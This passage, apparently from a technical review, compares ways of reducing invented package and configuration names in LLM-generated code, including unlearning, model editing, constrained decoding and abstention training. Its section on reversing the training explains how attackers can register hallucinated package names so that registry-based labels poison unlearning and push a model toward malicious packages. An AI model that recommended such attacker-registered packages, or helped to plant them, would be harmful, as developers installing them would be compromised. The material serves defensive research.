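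Self-refinement and retrieval did less for Rust. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, three open models started with hallucination rates of 19% to 22%. Self-refinement lowered these by 2 to 3 percentage points, while retrieval lowered two of them by 1 to 2 points and slightly raised the third. About 45% of the invented packages were parts of Rust's standard library that the models treated as separate packages. The self-refinement prompt also told the models to write standard library names in full, so some of the improvement may come from that instruction. The researchers consider these mix-ups less likely to lead to malware, so the number of names an attacker could exploit may have fallen by less than the overall rate.

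### Adaptive unlearning

Fine-tuning on correct answers shows a model what to write, whereas unlearning also trains it to avoid particular outputs. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, describe a method called adaptive unlearning, which repeats four steps:

1. The model answers a set of programming requests and lists the packages its code needs.
2. A program looks up each package in a saved copy of the PyPI list and labels it real or invented.
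3. Training makes the real names more probable and the invented names less probable, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the model already writes.
4. When a request stops producing inventions, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the loop continues with the new version.

Step 3 minimises a total loss, a number that is high when the model does what the researchers want to discourage:

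total loss = 1.00 × loss(real names) + 1.25 × loss(invented names) + 1.00 × loss(other text)

The first and last terms fall as the model gives that text more probability. The middle term falls as the model gives an invented name less probability than the original model did. An early version had no term for other text, and the model lost much of its coding ability and sometimes did not stop writing.

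One request was for a web framework that supports WSGI and ASGI, two standards for connecting Python programs to web servers. At first the model recommended `wsgi` and `asgi`, which the lookup labelled as invented. During training, the probabilities of these names fell towards zero, while those of `uvicorn` and `wsgiref` rose to near certainty. `uvicorn` is a sensible recommendation, but `wsgiref` comes with Python, so nobody needs to install it. The label only shows whether a name is in the registry, so training can reinforce a poor suggestion.

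The table compares adaptive unlearning with gradient ascent, a simpler method that only lowers the probability of invented names. The coding score is the average across four programming tests.

| | Invented, 7B model | Coding score, 7B | Invented, 16B model | Coding score, 16B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.23% | 67.0% | 27.75% | 77.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 7.20% | 67.0% | 13.75% | 77.4% |
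| Adaptive unlearning | 2.56% | 68.6% | 6.13% | 73.2% |

For the 7B model, adaptive unlearning was better than gradient ascent at both reducing inventions and preserving coding ability. For the 16B model, it lowered coding ability by about four points, while gradient ascent halved the inventions with almost no loss, so the better choice depends on how a developer weighs fewer inventions against coding ability.

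The researchers trained the model on 20 requests, chosen because its answers to them mixed real and invented packages, and tested it on 40 rewordings of them. The results show that the effect persists when the requests are reworded, but not that it extends to new tasks.

The researchers' figures only partly support their further conclusion that the method leaves the model's other behaviour largely unchanged. They measured how far the 7B model's probabilities had moved from the original's, on a scale where 0 means no change. The shift was 1.42 for questions about packages and only 0.08 for code, but 0.99 for general instructions.

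### Editing a small part of the model

*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* describes a lighter method called BOUND. The researchers looked for the parts of the model that most affect its preference for invented over real package names, and attached a small set of trainable numbers to the top five. Training used 50 requests and took less than two minutes, and the resulting file is about 731 kilobytes.

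BOUND was tested on three models, using new requests that had triggered inventions in most earlier attempts. The share of invented packages fell from 44.2% to 15.3% when the models listed packages, but only from 33.4% to 22.0% when they wrote install commands and from 26.2% to 22.8% when they wrote full programs. HumanEval scores changed by less than 1.5 points.

BOUND's training used package lists, and its effect mostly did not carry over to code. Adaptive unlearning may have the same weakness, because Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues mainly counted the packages that models named when asked.

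### How an attacker can reverse the training

Adaptive unlearning takes its labels from the registry, where anyone can add a name. If an attacker registers `asgi` before training begins, the lookup labels it real, and training makes the model more likely to recommend the attacker's package. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues call this oracle poisoning, where the oracle is the source of the labels. Nothing in the training loop would reveal the problem, so they advise using a saved copy of the registry that someone has audited for hostile registrations.

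Churilov connects this risk to the 25 invented names that people later registered. A developer who used the November 2026 registry without an audit would have labelled all 25 as real, even though training most needs to suppress the names that attract attackers most.

BOUND's labelling rule, which counts a package as real only if it had a release before the model's training cutoff, offers some protection against attackers who register invented package names. An attacker can study a model's output only once the model is available, which is after the cutoff, so the rule excludes packages registered as a result. It does not exclude a package that an attacker registered before the cutoff under a name that an older model also invented. The rule also labels every genuine package first published since the cutoff as invented, so training on these labels would steer the model away from new software.

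### Restricting output to listed names

PackMonitor, the system by Liu and colleagues, leaves the model unchanged and blocks invented names as the model writes them. It watches the output for a `pip install` command inside a block of code. While the model is writing a package name there, PackMonitor compares the letters so far with a list of 706,618 PyPI names and works out which tokens could still lead to a listed name. It gives every other token a probability of zero and rescales the rest:

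new probability = old probability / total old probability of all permitted tokens

The model can end the name only when the name is complete and on the list.

The researchers tested five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a program that kept generating new requests. The models invented between 3.25% and 8.39% of the packages without PackMonitor and none with it. Answers took 7% to 28% longer with PackMonitor. The paper describes the worst delay as about 0.2 seconds, but its detailed results show 0.58 seconds for CodeLlama. PackMonitor keeps the delay short by converting the list into a searchable form once, which takes about four seconds, and reusing it.

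HumanEval scores did not change. This is weak evidence that the method is harmless, because HumanEval tests models on writing short functions, which rarely need an install command.

A listed name can still be the wrong one. Suppose the list contains only `protobuf`, `google-auth` and `google-pasta`, and the model has already written `google-p`. Suppose also that it gives a 97% probability to the invented `google-protobuf`, 1% to `google-pasta`, and 2% to other unlisted names. PackMonitor blocks everything except `google-pasta`, raising its probability from 1% to 100%. A user who wanted Protocol Buffers would get a tool for rewriting Python code, and nothing in the answer would show that the model had originally given it a probability of only 1%. The full list usually offers more choices, but PackMonitor cannot go back and start again with `protobuf`.

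A listed package can also be malicious. Liu and colleagues recommend updating the list regularly, but each update would add any malicious packages attackers had registered since the last one. A company could avoid this by using the system's option to replace the PyPI list with its own list of approved packages.

PackMonitor's guarantee covers only `pip install` commands, which appeared in about 7% of the output in the 2024 study. It does not cover import lines or files that list a project's packages. The method also needs access to the model's token probabilities, so for a hosted model, the provider would have to add the method.

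### Seven methods compared

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* tested seven methods that need no retraining. The researchers asked eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to recommend packages for 1,000 tasks in each of four languages. The averages below weight all 32 combinations of model and language equally.

| Method | How it works | Average share of invented packages |
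|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Adds five relevant registry entries to the prompt | 18.1% |
| Greedy decoding | Always takes the most probable token | 25.6% |
| Self-refinement | Has the model review and revise its own list | 25.6% |
| Nudging | Lets a second model choose the token when the first is unsure | 26.5% |
| No defence | Picks tokens partly at random | 29.7% |
| Contrastive decoding | Favours tokens that a stronger model rates higher than a weaker one does | 29.8% |
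| ALCD | Applies DoLa only at selected steps | 33.8% |
| DoLa | Favours tokens that gain probability between the model's early and late processing layers | 38.0% |

Retrieval had the best average but not the best result everywhere. It cut the rate for Python from 22% to 11% but raised it for JavaScript from 23% to 36%. The researchers suspect a problem with their npm index or its settings. For Llama 3.1 8B, self-refinement worked best in all four languages. DoLa's poor average comes largely from the two DeepSeek models, whose rates reached 91%. For Mistral 7B, DoLa did slightly better than no defence.

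The researchers checked the programs' syntax but did not run them, so the paper does not show whether the code works under any of these methods. Nudging caused syntax errors in 29% of the Rust programs written by the larger DeepSeek model. Greedy decoding kept the syntax almost perfect for most models and had the best balance between avoiding inventions and recommending packages relevant to the task. The researchers did not test retrieval on full programs, so its lead applies only to package lists.

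None of the methods worked well when the user's request contained a made-up package name. The average rate was 73% without a defence and about 60% with either retrieval or self-refinement, the two best methods. Methods that only change how a model picks tokens add no information about which packages exist, and the false name in the prompt makes the model more likely to repeat it.

### Training a model to admit doubt

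A model that names no packages has an invention rate of zero. In the BOUND study, Llama 3.1 named no packages, invented or real, when asked for install commands after ordinary fine-tuning. Refusals distort comparisons similarly, as GPT-5.4-mini's did in Churilov's study. Anyone reporting a lower invention rate should therefore also report how often the model declined to answer and how many tasks it completed.

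Training can instead aim to make a model refuse only where it is likely to be wrong. The scoring argument of Kalai and colleagues suggests how, and several teams have now applied it to rewards during training. In *TruthRL* (2025), a model answers the same question several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. Suppose one answer is wrong and another is "I don't know". If both score −1, neither is above average, so training favours neither. If "I don't know" scores 0 instead, the average is −0.5, so training favours admitting doubt. After training, the model refused more often on one group of questions and less often on another.

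*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) makes the penalty for a wrong answer adjustable during training, much as Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. For medical diagnosis, for example, it suggests a penalty of 100 points, so that the model gains by answering only if it is more than 99% sure. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) instead adjusts the reward for abstaining, and reports that this controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination across several models.

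Fixed rewards can also make a model stop answering too early in training. Suppose a model at the start of training is right 20% of the time, and gains a point for each right answer and loses one for each wrong answer. Its average score for answering is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so it does better by always abstaining. Once every answer in a group is "I don't know", all the scores are equal and learning stops. *KARL* (2026) calls this an "abstention trap" and reports that the trap can keep accuracy from improving or even lower it.

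No published study appears to have trained a model in this way on package names or security settings. The method could suit both. A model can list only the packages it has high confidence in. For a setting, "I don't know of an option that does this" is a useful answer because it prompts the user to check the manual.

### Reading documentation before writing

A model can also look up information it lacks. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a system that works out which libraries a task needs, searches the web for their official documentation, and extracts import lines and short examples, such as `from langchain.tools import tool`. The model then writes its program using these extracts.

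The system discards the explanatory text, which saves space but would be risky for security controls. An example can show that a setting exists, but the setting's limits usually appear in the explanation. For instance, a sample deny rule for Claude Code would not show that a Python script can still open the denied file.

*From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) examined 2,034 episodes in which a coding agent hit a failure, and the agent turned first to documentation in only 109 of them (5.4%). After reading documentation, agents were much less likely than usual to run a test next. A setting that the software ignores causes no failure, so an agent that looks things up only after an error would never check it. A developer who wants agents to read the manual for a security setting probably has to make that a fixed step.

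### What carries over to settings and flags

Adaptive unlearning and PackMonitor both need a list that separates real names from invented ones. No single list covers every program's settings, but many programs have their own list. The password-quality library has a fixed table of options, and Terraform's providers define every argument they accept. Restricting a model to such a list is feasible. Maninger and colleagues did this for web requests and eliminated invented endpoints and parameters.

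However, restricting the model can make a security file worse if the program has no setting for what the user wants. Suppose a user asks for a ban on reusing the last 12 passwords, and the model starts to write `remember = 12` in `pwquality.conf`. That option belongs to another module, so once a restricted model has written `re`, it could be forced to finish with `retry`, a real option that sets how many times a user may try to enter a new password. The file would then allow 12 attempts, whereas the unrestricted model's line would have had no effect. A restricted model must therefore be allowed to answer that no suitable setting exists.

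Unlearning is harder to transfer to security settings. `remember` is correct in one password module but not in another, so training would have to suppress it only where it is wrong. Developers would need labels for each program and version, and would have to update them as the software changed. One advantage is that an outsider cannot make an invented setting real by registering it, because the program's developers decide which names it accepts.

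Retrieval is better suited to settings, because a tool can supply the manual for the installed version without retraining the model. The Terraform experiments support this, although documentation helped much more with making files valid than with making them match the request. For environment variables, free-form tags and files such as `.claudeignore`, there may be no complete list to supply, so the model must be able to report that it found no evidence the control exists.
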